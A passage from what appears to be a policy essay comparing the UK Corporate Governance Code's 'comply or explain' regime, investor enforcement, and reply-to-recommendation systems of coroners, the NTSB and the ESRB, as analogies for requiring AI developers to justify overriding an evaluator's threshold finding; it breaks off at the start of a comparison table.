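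Explanations tend to be weakest for departures that a company intends to continue. The FRC found in 2021 that these explanations gave readers less insight, particularly when they concerned the chair's independence or tenure. Many companies that combined the jobs of chair and chief executive said they had sufficiently separated the responsibilities, but described few if any of the checks they relied on. By contrast, a company that has unexpectedly lost a director can explain its non-compliance in two sentences. This pattern is a bad sign for the AI proposal, because a developer that proceeds against a threshold finding does so deliberately and may not intend to reverse the decision.

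### Two explanations under the FRC's five criteria

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 illustrates its five-point checklist with several weak explanations and one that it considers good.

In one of the weak explanations, a company that departed from Provision 9 says that its board supports the chairman's appointment "to retain their skills and experience and ensure continuity of service for customers".

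The good explanation comes from the engine maker Rolls-Royce and concerns Provision 32, which says that the chair of a remuneration committee should already have served on such a committee for at least 12 months. According to Rolls-Royce's *Directors' Report* for 2019, Ruth Cairnie, who chaired the committee, left the board at the end of that year to concentrate on her other commitments. Irene Dorner, who had joined the committee only five months earlier, replaced her on 1 January 2020. The table applies the criteria to both explanations.

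| What the FRC asks for | The weak explanation | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|
| Background: name the provision and describe the circumstances | Does not explain why the chair was not independent | Names the provision and explains that the previous committee chair had left |
| Rationale: describe the alternative and give convincing reasons for it | Mentions skills, experience and continuity, without naming any skill or explaining why a new chair would lack it | Describes Dorner's relevant experience in detail, but not why she was a better choice than other members |
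| Risks: identify them and describe what the company is doing about them | Nothing | Names no risk, but describes preparation that would reduce one |
| Timescale: state whether the departure is temporary and, if so, when it should end | Nothing | Gives no end date, though readers can work one out |
| Clarity: be understandable and persuasive | Understandable but not persuasive | Understandable and fairly persuasive |

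The weak explanation fails mainly because it doesn't address the reason for the provision, which is that a chair with close ties to the company may not challenge its executives. Readers would want to know what those ties are and who on the board can stand up to the chair, but the explanation covers neither and would be equally true of a good chair or a bad one.

Rolls-Royce gives a much better rationale. Dorner had attended six meetings of the committee and had spent four years on the audit committee, which the company says gave her insight into the financial targets used in executive bonuses. She had earlier managed human resources for a workforce of 55,000 at HSBC. She had also joined Cairnie in consulting shareholders about the new pay policy. These details are specific to Dorner and the job, so another company couldn't copy them into its own report.

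The FRC marks this explanation as meeting all five criteria, which seems generous. Rolls-Royce never identifies the risk, which is presumably that an inexperienced committee chair would find it harder to resist executives who want more pay. It also doesn't state when the departure will end, although a reader who notices that Dorner joined the committee on 1 August 2019 can work out that she would complete her 12 months the following August. The same report lists at least two other directors on the committee, but Rolls-Royce doesn't mention whether either could have taken over.

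Still, Rolls-Royce was candid. Dorner took over on the first day of 2020, so the company could arguably have claimed full compliance for 2019 and put off disclosing the departure for a year. But the departure was easy to explain because it was short and followed an unexpected resignation. A board that wants to keep a founder as chair indefinitely would find its departure harder to explain, and the FRC's best-known example won't help it much.

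### A good explanation for a questionable decision

The criteria mostly test how well a company explains its decision, and a company can explain a doubtful decision well. For example, the FRC's 2025 review describes a company that had reviewed its board's performance internally, although Provision 21 of the 2018 Code says a board should have outside help with this at least every three years. The company explained only that it had used an anonymous questionnaire to encourage honest answers. The FRC thought this gave some insight but wanted more, including the date of the last external review, the reason for not holding one, and some of the findings.

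It then offered a stronger version, in which a company due for an external review in 2021 had put it off each year because its board's membership kept changing. The company had held internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of a third-party survey, and would decide during 2025 what to do next.

This explanation is more informative, but it describes a board that has avoided outside scrutiny for years and still hasn't committed to any. Its reason is debatable, because a board with many new members might benefit more than most from an outside opinion. The explanation refers readers elsewhere for details, but doesn't give the date of the last external review or report any findings. It gives a sceptical investor enough information to ask some awkward questions, which may be as much as an explanation can do.

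An AI developer could write something similar about a threshold finding. It could identify the finding, describe its own additional testing and promise to reconsider in three months, then publish much the same statement three months later. Each statement might score well on the FRC's checklist while the model remained in use without the safeguards. The FRC's 2021 guidance required companies with an indefinite departure to explain it afresh every year, which would at least make repetition visible, but the 2026 version omits this requirement.

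### Whether explanations have improved

The FRC has sounded more positive in recent years. Its 2025 review described many good developments over the previous five years, including clearer reporting on companies' purpose, culture and diversity. It was more guarded about explanations for departures, which it did not include among those developments. It found some narrow and unclear and others highly transparent. One company had kept an executive chair, and the FRC praised it for explaining both why it valued that person and how it protected the board's independence.

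A year later the FRC again found good examples, in which companies covered the risks, what they were doing about them and whether the arrangement was temporary. But it called the overall quality "inconsistent" and said explanations still needed to improve.

These two judgments are compatible, and together they suggest modest progress. In 2020 the FRC struggled to find any robust explanations, and it can now point to several. But its discussions of explanations in 2021, 2024 and 2025 give no equivalent of the 2020 finding that four out of 74 were high quality, so it's unclear whether the share today would be 10% or 50%.

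Some of the apparent progress may come from the change in what companies have to explain. In 2021, the departures that most companies failed to explain effectively were from the provisions on pensions and on departing executives' shares. Once pension departures had largely disappeared, the average quality of explanations would have improved even if no board had become better at writing them. The opposite may have happened in 2026, when more of the departures concerned chairs, a kind that companies have always found hard to justify.

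The FRC has also relaxed its standard. In 2021 it expected companies to address all five criteria and warned that shareholder support was not enough by itself. In 2026 it calls the criteria a helpful checklist, and it still encourages companies to mention shareholder support but has dropped the warning. The weak explanations it quotes are lightly edited versions of those it used in 2021, and the Rolls-Royce example is the same, so the new guidance offers little fresh evidence about how companies write today. The FRC could find out fairly easily by repeating its 2020 exercise each year and publishing the number of explanations that pass.

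## Do investors punish weak explanations, and do departures turn out badly?

Shareholders in British companies do vote against boards, usually over pay, but there is little evidence that they punish boards for explaining departures badly. They may be wrong not to, because in the early years of the Code, companies that gave poor explanations, or none, went on to produce noticeably lower returns for investors than other companies. That doesn't prove that departing from the Code caused the lower returns, since bad management could easily lead to both.

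### How investors are supposed to enforce the Code

In theory, an investor who finds a company's explanation unconvincing takes it up with the board, usually in private. If the board neither changes course nor gives better reasons, the investor votes against some of the directors or sells the shares. Boards know this could happen, so they either follow the provision or make sure they have a good case for departing from it.

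Shareholders have the legal power to punish weak explanations. A majority can remove a director at any time, and the Code recommends that every director stand for re-election each year. The law also gives shareholders a binding vote on the company's pay policy at least every three years, and an annual advisory vote on the remuneration report, which sets out what the directors received.

Using these powers takes effort, though, and most of the benefit goes to other shareholders. A fund that owns 1% of a company does all the work of studying its explanation and gets 1% of any improvement. Cheffins and Reddy note that British public companies have typically lacked shareholders with stakes large enough to make close monitoring worthwhile.

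Investors can't always sell their shares either. A fund that tracks a share index has to hold the companies in it, whatever its managers think of the companies' boards.

Companies don't put their compliance statements to a vote, so shareholders can vote against a weak explanation only indirectly. An investor who dislikes the reasons for keeping a long-serving chair can vote against the chair's re-election, but an investor unhappy with the company's profits can do the same, and the vote count doesn't show their reasons.

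### Poor explanations that investors ignored

People have long doubted whether anybody reads the explanations. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) mentions 2009 research for the European Commission that questioned how closely anyone was monitoring companies' statements.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), an earlier paper on the same 245 companies as their 2010 study, provides more direct evidence. If investors were objecting to weak explanations, companies would probably improve them, but most repeated the same explanation every year until they complied in full. Companies that stopped complying gave no better explanations. The researchers found only one company in the whole sample that gave a specific, checkable reason for a new departure that wasn't purely temporary.

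The average explanation improved after 2001, but companies with poor explanations were also moving to full compliance faster than companies with good ones. Arcot and colleagues conclude that any shareholder pressure was for compliance rather than for better reasons. But investors may have left alone the companies that had good reasons and pushed the rest to comply, which is roughly how the Code is supposed to work.

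Some companies may also have explained themselves in private, publishing a weak paragraph and then giving their largest shareholders a full account in a meeting. The researchers accept this but point out that a company with good reasons could publish them at almost no extra cost. In the AI case, private explanations would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the people at risk would never hear them.

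Investors may be judging a company's share price instead of its explanation. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain": market discipline and non-compliance with the Combined Code*, tested this idea on FTSE 100 companies that had departed from the Code year after year. They found a prima facie link between a company's share price performance and its investors' tolerance of the departures. Investors seemed to rely on the price rather than compare the company's arrangement with the one in the Code, which is harder. The evidence is only suggestive, because few companies of that size depart persistently and investors may have had other reasons for staying quiet.

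The supermarket chain Morrisons fits the pattern well. According to Arcot and colleagues, it departed from six of the eight provisions they studied and explained the departures poorly or not at all. It had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. Its shares kept up with the market until July 2004, and shareholders apparently didn't raise the issue.

Then Morrisons took over its rival Safeway and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed quickly by three more. Over the next year its shares underperformed the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

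The company's governance was already public knowledge, so it was the fall in profits that prompted shareholders to act. By then they had lost a good deal of money. The equivalent for AI would be investors who asked about a threshold finding only after the model had caused harm.

### Departures that investors penalise

Companies often make the opposite complaint, that investors object to any departure and ignore the reasons for it. In November 2005 the chairman of the publisher Informa wrote to the Financial Times that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations at best, and at worst criticised a company for failing to tick every box. Cheffins and Reddy agree that shareholders give explanations little consideration. They argue that boards therefore adopt arrangements that don't suit them, because complying is easier than defending a departure.

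Proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, could make this worse. They have to cover many meetings in a few months, and checking whether a chair has served more than nine years is much quicker than deciding whether the board had a good reason for keeping them.

An adviser's own policy can also matter more than the Code. Cheffins and Reddy call what the Code says about executive pay superficial compared with the detailed policies of proxy advisers and large investors. Companies are likely to watch those policies closely because shareholders vote on pay, and Cheffins and Reddy think this probably shapes pay considerably more than the Code does. A board might therefore follow every provision on pay and still face a protest, or depart from one with little trouble because the advisers don't mind.

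However, shareholders sometimes protest even when advisers haven't recommended it. *The Public Register Is Gone; Shareholder Dissent Remains* (2026), by Equiniti, a firm that helps companies run their shareholder votes, looked at meetings held between January and May 2026. Fourteen resolutions on companies' powers to issue shares received less than 80% support, though neither ISS nor Glass Lewis had recommended voting against any of them. Equiniti attributes these results mainly to who owned the shares.

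Large investors also have their own policies. Aviva Investors' *2026 AGM season* (2026) reports that the firm supported 77.6% of pay resolutions at British annual meetings in the first half of 2026. It opposed most "hybrid" plans, which combine share awards that depend on performance with others that don't. It also saw some companies adopt its recommendations on deferring bonuses, so a clearly stated policy seems to influence boards. But this influence pushes companies to adopt the investor's preferred practice rather than to explain a different one.

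In March 2026 the FRC appealed directly to investors and proxy advisers to count a well-reasoned departure in a board's favour rather than treat it as a governance failure.

Regulators have long made this appeal. A committee reviewing the Code complained about box-ticking in 1998. Arcot and colleagues record that under the 2003 version, institutional shareholders were supposed to consider explanations carefully, reply in writing if they didn't accept one, and avoid box-ticking. The FRC is still asking more than twenty years later, which suggests that asking hasn't worked very well.

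Most of the evidence for this complaint is testimony, and companies have an interest in blaming their investors. High rates of full compliance are consistent with the complaint, but they would also be high if most provisions suited most companies. There are also clear exceptions, such as Marks & Spencer, whose shareholders re-elected Archie Norman almost unanimously after the board explained why it wanted to keep him. The explanation may have persuaded them, or they may just have been happy with the company.

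Investors who don't read explanations can overlook poor ones if they judge a company by its share price, or penalise good ones if they judge it by a checklist. In both cases the company gains little by writing a better explanation, which is probably one reason so many explanations are boilerplate.

### The 20% rule and the public register

Since 2014 the Code has asked companies to respond to large protest votes, which Provision 4 now defines as at least 20% of votes going against the board's recommendation. When the company announces the results, it should say how it will consult shareholders about their reasons. It should then publish an update within six months and a final summary in its next annual report. The board has usually won the vote, so the company has to respond to a minority of shareholders but doesn't have to do what they want.

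From 2017 the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, kept a central list of these votes, called the Public Register, at the government's request. It covered companies in the FTSE All-Share index and recorded the size of each large protest vote and whether the company had responded.

The Investment Association no longer updates the register. In October 2025 the business minister Blair McDougall announced that the government would ask for its closure, as part of a package to cut the cost of regulation. In *Regulation Action Plan*, McDougall (2025) justified this by saying that the register duplicated the Code's own requirements. The Investment Association's *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) said that the register had achieved its purpose and that disclosure under the Code would continue to meet its objectives.

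Tom Powdrill, a governance specialist, was more critical of the closure. He told IPE, a magazine for pension funds and other institutional investors, that it and other recent changes together looked like a reduction in transparency and accountability. IPE reported that a group headed by the chief executive of the London Stock Exchange had lobbied for the closure. The group also called the 20% threshold "arbitrary and distorting" and wanted to abolish the related duty to report on consultation.

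The claim of duplication is only partly right. Companies still have to publish the same information, but anyone who wants to know how many companies faced a protest, or which faced the same protest twice, now has to search hundreds of separate announcements or rely on a firm like Equiniti to do it.

The register gives mixed evidence on whether companies changed course. IR Impact's *Increasing number of investors vote against FTSE 250 pay deals* (2020) reports 151 companies on the register in 2018 and 158 in 2019, about a quarter of the index, so protests did not become rarer in the register's first years. Investment Week's *IA warns 32 FTSE All-Share 'worst offenders' of shareholder revolts* reports that 32 companies faced opposition on the same resolutions in both 2017 and 2018, which the Investment Association took to mean that they had not responded sufficiently to investors.

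Those 32 were about a fifth of the companies listed in 2018, so most companies on the list that year were not facing a repeat of a protest from the year before. Some companies that dropped off the list may have changed what they were doing. Others may have persuaded investors, or had no similar resolution to put to a vote.

The last entries, for meetings in 2025, show that companies were good at making the first response. By my reckoning the simplest measure is the vote on the annual remuneration report, where 24 companies

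 faced opposition of at least 20%. Of these, 22 published a statement with their results. The Investment Association's *Public Register* shows a later update for only five of them, but this means very little. The register closed before the six-month deadline had arrived for all but one of the 24, and that company had published its update.

A company can publish both documents and change nothing, of course. Equiniti found that several of the pay protests in early 2026 repeated earlier ones. It counted 52 resolutions with less than 80% support, out of about 3,800:

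- 19 on executive pay
- 14 on share capital
- 13 on the election of directors
- 6 on other matters

That is only 1.4% of resolutions, although the share of companies affected is higher because each company puts many resolutions to its meeting. Investors who voted against directors often targeted the chairs of remuneration committees, so even some of those votes were protests about pay.

Directors rarely lose their seats over shareholder protests. All 41 directors on the register's main list of contested re-elections for 2025 won, although one faced opposition of 42.5%. Some directors may step down before a vote they expect to lose, so the list may understate the effect of shareholder pressure. Still, a board that writes a vague paragraph about its chair's independence has little reason to fear removal.

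### The proposal to end the vote on pay reports

UK shareholders may soon lose one of their regular opportunities to protest. IPE reports that on 7 September 2026 the government launched a consultation that proposes removing the annual advisory vote on the remuneration report. The proposal is part of *Modernising corporate reporting*, the government's broad plan to shorten and simplify annual reports. The reason given in *Government consultation on modernising corporate reporting* (2026), a summary by the law firm BCLP, is that shareholders already vote separately on pay policy every three years.

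The policy vote sets limits on what a company may pay, while the report vote lets shareholders object to what the board did within those limits. If a board awarded a large bonus after a bad year, shareholders might have to wait two years for the next policy vote.

The report vote also produces more protests. In the register's entries for 2025, 24 companies faced large opposition to their remuneration reports and 12 to their pay policies, partly because companies hold the report vote every year. Each of these protests triggers the duty to respond under Provision 4. The proposal would end the annual report vote, so boards would have to answer their critics less often.

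Investors could still vote against the chair of the remuneration committee. This is a stronger sanction in one respect, because a director who loses an election has to leave. Three of the 24 companies lost their advisory votes outright but had no legal duty to change what they had paid. But some investors will hesitate to vote against a person when they only want to object to a bonus.

Pensions Expert reports that Caroline Escott, who chairs the Governance for Growth Investor Campaign, has questioned the proposal. The government hasn't decided. According to ICAS's *UK Government issues long-awaited consultation on modernising corporate reporting* (2026), the consultation runs until 30 November 2026.

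### How companies that departed performed

In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno made the best-known case for letting companies depart from a code. They argue that companies that depart for genuine reasons outperform the others, and that mechanically following best practice doesn't always improve performance.

Arcot and colleagues (2005) sorted companies' explanations by whether they contained specific, verifiable facts about the company. They then compared the stock market returns of two hypothetical portfolios. One held companies that complied in full or gave specific explanations, and the other held companies that departed from the code and gave only general explanations or none. The first portfolio earned 5% a year more than the second.

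Returns tend to differ between small and large companies, and between companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets and those whose shares are expensive. When Arcot and Bruno compared companies that were similar in both respects, the gap grew to more than 12% a year.

Compliance by itself made no significant difference. Companies that departed from the code and gave specific reasons earned about as much as companies that complied, while those that departed without giving a specific reason did badly.

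These returns are also the best evidence on whether investors sell. Shares in companies with poor explanations went on to do badly, which suggests that investors had not taken the explanations into account. If they had, the price would have fallen at once, and anyone buying afterwards would have earned a normal return. Arcot and colleagues say that a gap of 12% is hardly compatible with many investors trading on the quality of explanations.

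The gap is large enough to be somewhat suspicious. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have been rising or falling to keep doing so, and they say that differences in momentum between the groups were probably significant. The period also includes the end of the technology boom, when some kinds of company did far worse than others for reasons unrelated to their boards. The study also splits 245 companies into several groups, so a few disasters could have a large effect on a group's results.

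Even a reliable gap would not show that poor explanations, or the departures behind them, caused poor returns. Competent managers may be better at both running a company and describing what they do. In that case, an investor could treat a poor explanation as a warning sign, but forcing the company to write a better one wouldn't improve its results.

The researchers also didn't judge whether a reason made business sense. A company could give a specific but poor reason, or describe an excellent one badly. So the results concern companies that documented their reasons, which may not be the same companies that had good reasons.

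If MacNeil and Li are right that investors tolerate departures only while a company is doing well, companies that run into trouble will come under pressure to comply. The companies still departing will then tend to be the successful ones, which will make departures look safer than they are. Morrisons began to bring its board into line with the code after its profits collapsed, so a study of only the companies departing in 2006 could have missed it.

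The Morrisons case doesn't show that departing from the code causes failure either, because large takeovers also go wrong at companies with conventional boards. Independent directors might have questioned the Safeway deal more closely, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped it or handled it better.

Some departures may do no apparent harm because of who owns the company. In *Do Standard Corporate Governance Practices Matter in Family Firms?*, Arcot and Bruno find that family firms are more likely to depart from best practice on the make-up of the board, but that their weaker governance standards aren't associated with lower performance. A family with a large stake has the motive and the power to watch the managers, so independent directors may add less. This supports the Cadbury committee's view that companies differ, though the argument holds only if the family's interests match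 those of the other shareholders.

All of this research covers listed companies, as the economist Klein acknowledged in *All Firms Are Not Alike* (2006) when discussing Arcot and Bruno's work. It also measures results for shareholders, so it can't show whether a departure harmed anyone else.

### The case for abolishing the Code

Cheffins and Reddy think the Code has outlived its usefulness. They accept that early versions probably made managers more accountable, but argue that the Code's good practices are now so well established that most companies would follow them without it. They think much of the rest repeats the law or states the obvious.

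The Code now takes more work to follow. It grew from 748 words in 1992 to 4,230 in 2018, and even companies that comply with every provision now have to describe how they apply the principles. If investors' dislike of departures means companies are only partly free to explain, they are doing the extra work of a flexible system without getting much flexibility.

Cheffins and Reddy also suggest that heavy governance requirements may have helped to drive companies off the stock market, though they describe this as at best one cause among several. The number of companies listed in London fell from just under 2,000 in the early 1990s to 1,124 in 2021.

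Defenders of the Code can point to its effect on what companies do. The FRC's 2012 paper credits it with making fully independent audit committees normal in the UK well before European law required even one independent member. Arcot and colleagues report that between 1998 and 2004, the share of companies limiting directors' notice periods to one year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Compliance rose most in these areas, where the 1998 Code went furthest beyond the Cadbury version.

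Cheffins and Reddy could accept all of this and reply that the Code has served its purpose and is no longer needed. As evidence, they cite companies the Code didn't cover, many of which had separate chairs and chief executives, audit committees and a good number of independent directors. But these companies were raising money from investors who had learned from the Code what a respectable board looks like, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if there were no Code at all.

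Other defenders want to change how people use the Code. The Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* calls for companies to "apply and explain". Arcot and colleagues had earlier suggested "apply or explain", so that a company with a proper explanation would count as having followed the Code. A new name might reduce the stigma a little, but it wouldn't give investors more time to read the explanations.

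MacNeil and Li reached almost the opposite conclusion to Cheffins and Reddy. They thought people overstated the benefits of flexibility and that Parliament could make the Code part of ordinary company law.

A sensible middle course is to decide, provision by provision, whether to allow departures. Arcot and colleagues found that 98% of companies complied by 2004 with the provision that non-executives should make up at least a third of the board, and that those that departed were more likely to give no reason than a specific one. Making that provision compulsory would have done little harm. Companies had much better and more varied reasons for not naming a senior independent director, so the freedom to depart from that provision was worth keeping.

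Cheffins and Reddy would still have the listing rules require companies to discuss many of the same governance topics, but companies would no longer have to compare themselves with recommended practices. This would save effort and remove the temptation to tick boxes, but it would also make unusual arrangements harder to notice. Shareholders can see that a chair has stayed too long, and ask why, partly because the Code says nine years is normally enough.

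## What happens when the explanation must answer a specific outside recommendation?

A board that departs from a general code can simply say that its company is different, but a developer that rejects a threshold finding has to answer what the evaluator found, because the evaluator has already examined the developer's model.

In some ways a specific finding makes a good explanation easier to enforce. The evaluator knows the finding exists, so the developer can't leave it out unnoticed, as some companies did with their long-serving chairs. The evaluator also knows the subject well enough to recognise an evasive reply. But a specific finding can be wrong, so the developer needs a fair way to dispute it. The Code comes closest to this situation when a company has to respond to a protest vote of 20% or more, but the shareholders who voted against the board don't have to give their reasons.

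Coroners in England and Wales, accident investigators in the United States and a financial watchdog in the European Union all send specific findings or recommendations to outside bodies and expect a reply. The three systems differ most in what happens after the reply.

### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners investigate deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk to other people's lives, and the coroner believes somebody should act on it, the coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to a person or organisation that may be able to do so, such as a hospital, a government department or a private company. The law firm Mills & Reeve counts 713 of these reports in 2024, up from 569 the year before.

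The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chapter 16*, part of the Chief Coroner's guidance, gives the recipient of a coroner's report 56 days to reply unless the coroner agrees to an extension. The reply must either set out action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes no action. This is very close to comply or explain, except that the coroner may only raise a concern and must leave the remedy to the recipient.

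Recipients sometimes believe that the coroner has misunderstood the facts. The coroner cannot withdraw the report, even after accepting that it was mistaken, so the recipient's remedy is to explain in its reply why it will take no action. The guidance also accepts that two coroners could reasonably disagree about whether the same facts call for action.

The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply online. Officials first remove personal details and anything that could help someone cause a death, such as the name and quantity of a substance.

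Coroners can do very little to follow up. Under the guidance, they would exceed their powers by chasing a missing reply or asking for more detail about a vague one. They can write to the bereaved family to explain that the recipient has broken the law, as long as they don't express irritation, and copy the letter to the recipient. They can also forward an inadequate reply to another body that may find it useful, such as a regulator.

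Nobody can fine the recipient of a coroner's report for failing to reply, but the judiciary publishes a list of non-responders every six months. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of Future Deaths Report Publication Process Flowchart* (2026), officials remove an entry once a reply arrives. The coroner doesn't judge whether the reply is adequate, so a vague paragraph is presumably enough to have an organisation removed from the list.

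### How recipients answer coroners

The official list, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), is short. It contains 25 reports for which replies were due between January and mid-December 2024, and only three for the six months to June 2026. The companies named since 2024 include the question-and-answer website Quora and the standards body BSI Group, but most of the names are public bodies. The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the law on coroners, appears in seven of the 25 entries for 2024.

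Researchers have found far more missing replies. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, an analysis by the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and another 741 had received only partial responses.

Part of the gap arises because the Tracker's figures cover about 12 years, while the official list goes back only to 2024 and drops organisations that reply late. Some replies may also have reached the coroner without being published. The true non-response rate is therefore probably lower than 28%, but members of the public looking for a reply would still often not find one.

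Response rates vary a good deal between types of recipient. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* examined coroners' reports on deaths involving blood-thinning drugs and gives these figures:

| Recipient | Reports received | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| NHS bodies | 118 | 60 |
| Government bodies | 17 | 5 |
| Professional bodies | 21 | 4 |
| Care homes | 9 | 1 |
| Private companies | 4 | 1 |

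NHS bodies replied on time to only 38% of the reports they received. The figures for care homes (many of which are private businesses) and other companies are too small to show that businesses are worse at replying than public bodies, but they don't suggest that businesses are better.

The replies are often poor. Baker and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, read 210 responses to coroners' reports on mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. Some organisations gave generic answers that did not address the coroner's concerns. Others cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation. This is discouraging, because one might expect boilerplate to be harder to write in reply to a report about one person's death.

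It is also unclear how many deaths the system prevents. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) set out to review published research on reports about mental health and suicide, and noted that there was little evidence that the system works.

### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Unlike a coroner, it usually specifies how to fix the problem it finds. It sends its recommendations to whoever is best placed to act, including regulators, manufacturers, airlines and trade unions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* counts more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, including 131 in 2025.

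The legal duty to reply is much narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and rail regulators, has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the NTSB. The Secretary must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it, and must give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The NTSB must publish its recommendations and the Secretary's responses in a free public database.

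Companies have no duty to respond to NTSB recommendations, but the agency's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year until the recommendation is closed.

The NTSB then evaluates the reply and gives the recommendation a public status. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen of these, including:

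- **Closed, acceptable action:** the recipient has done what the NTSB recommended
- **Closed, acceptable alternate action:** the recipient has met the same objective in another way
- **Closed, reconsidered:** the recipient has refused and the NTSB agrees with its reasons, or the recommendation was unnecessary or sent to the wrong body
- **Open, unacceptable response:** the recipient disagrees or is acting too slowly, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider
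- **Closed, unacceptable action:** the recipient still disagrees, and the NTSB thinks further discussion would be pointless

There is also a separate status for recipients that never replied.

The NTSB's "Reconsidered" status is especially useful for comply or explain because it lets the NTSB admit publicly that a refusal was justified. A recipient can earn it by showing that the recommended action would not work or might create other problems. This gives a company with a strong case a reason to set it out properly, which the Code rarely does. If the case is weak, the public record shows that the investigators were not persuaded.

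The process can work even when the recipient has no duty to reply. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB found that a lock ring was missing from part of the tail controls, which let the mechanism unscrew in flight. It sent recommendations to two regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that could make the part harder to assemble correctly. In April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, the NTSB closed three recommendations as acceptably completed.

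### How many recommendations recipients adopt

In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, counting each recipient separately, so recipients satisfied it in 88% of these cases. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, written when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations, gives a similar success rate of almost 82% since 1967.

The 2025 figure leaves out every recommendation that was still open. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that recipients eventually adopt most recommendations but never adopt many others. Hundreds more stay open for years while federal agencies debate whether the safety benefits justify the cost.

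Some recipients act on far fewer recommendations than average. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The FRA is part of a department that must by law explain its refusals, so a duty to explain evidently doesn't guarantee action.

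The high overall rates also don't show that recipients act because of public grading. Many recommendations are cheap to adopt and obviously sensible, and a manufacturer that ignores one after a fatal crash might have to defend that decision in court if there is another crash.

If a recipient keeps refusing a recommendation, the NTSB can appeal to Congress. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49 Transportation*, a summary of the statute, the NTSB's annual report must list recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable in the past year, with explanations from both the NTSB and the recipient. Congress can then require the change, which the NTSB cannot do.

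The aftermath of the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows how slow the response to outside recommendations can be. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later and issued 50 recommendations. In July 2026 it complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the NTSB was urging the House and Senate to reconcile two competing bills. One of its recommendations would require equipment that, in simulations, could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

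### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, such as a housing boom that could bring down several banks at once. Under its governing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, it can recommend action only to public bodies, namely the EU itself, member states, national authorities and European institutions such as the European Central Bank.

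A recipient must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, and must justify any inaction. The ESRB calls this "act or explain". It sets the deadline for a reply separately in each recommendation.

Many of the ESRB's recommendations apply to authorities across the EU, so they are rather like a governance code. *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2023) covers more specific ones, which the ESRB sent to Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden in 2019 about weaknesses in their housing markets. These are closer to a threshold finding, because the ESRB had identified the problem in each country before asking it to act.

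An ESRB handbook (2016) sets out the grading system. Assessors from the ESRB's member institutions grade each recipient on each part of the recommendation. A recipient that has acted gets one of five grades, from fully compliant (worth 1) to non-compliant (worth 0). A recipient that has not acted gets 1 if it has sufficiently explained why and 0 otherwise.

An explanation counts as much as full compliance if it is convincing, and for nothing if it isn't. The FRC has for years asked investors to treat explanations roughly this way.

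The assessors then combine the grades into a weighted average, which can hide a serious failure. In the handbook's worked example, an authority is materially non-compliant with one part of a recommendation and partially compliant with another. Its overall score is still 0.78, or "largely compliant", partly because it gave a good explanation for not acting on a third part. The ESRB can reduce this problem by giving the most important parts more weight.

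Recipients have several protections. At least two people assess each recipient, and nobody assesses their own country. A recipient that would get a middling or poor grade can provide more information before the grade becomes final. If it still disagrees, it can ask the ESRB to attach its objection to the report.

If the ESRB judges an explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and any relevant European supervisory authority, but it cannot punish the recipient. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the recipient can ask to take part in the discussion. The ESRB decides case by case whether to make a recommendation public, and it publishes a summary of its assessment of each public recommendation.

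Recent compliance grades from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) have been high. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) reports that every recipient was fully or largely compliant with guidance on a type of capital buffer for banks. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) rates three European supervisory authorities as largely compliant with a request to analyse obstacles to a coordinated response to cyberattacks.

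These authorities may well have done what the ESRB asked. But the assessors work for institutions that other members will grade in turn, which gives them some reason to be lenient. The grades can also arrive late. The three authorities delivered their analysis by July 2025, but the ESRB did not publish its assessment until June 2026.

### The three systems compared

| | Coroners | NTSB | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
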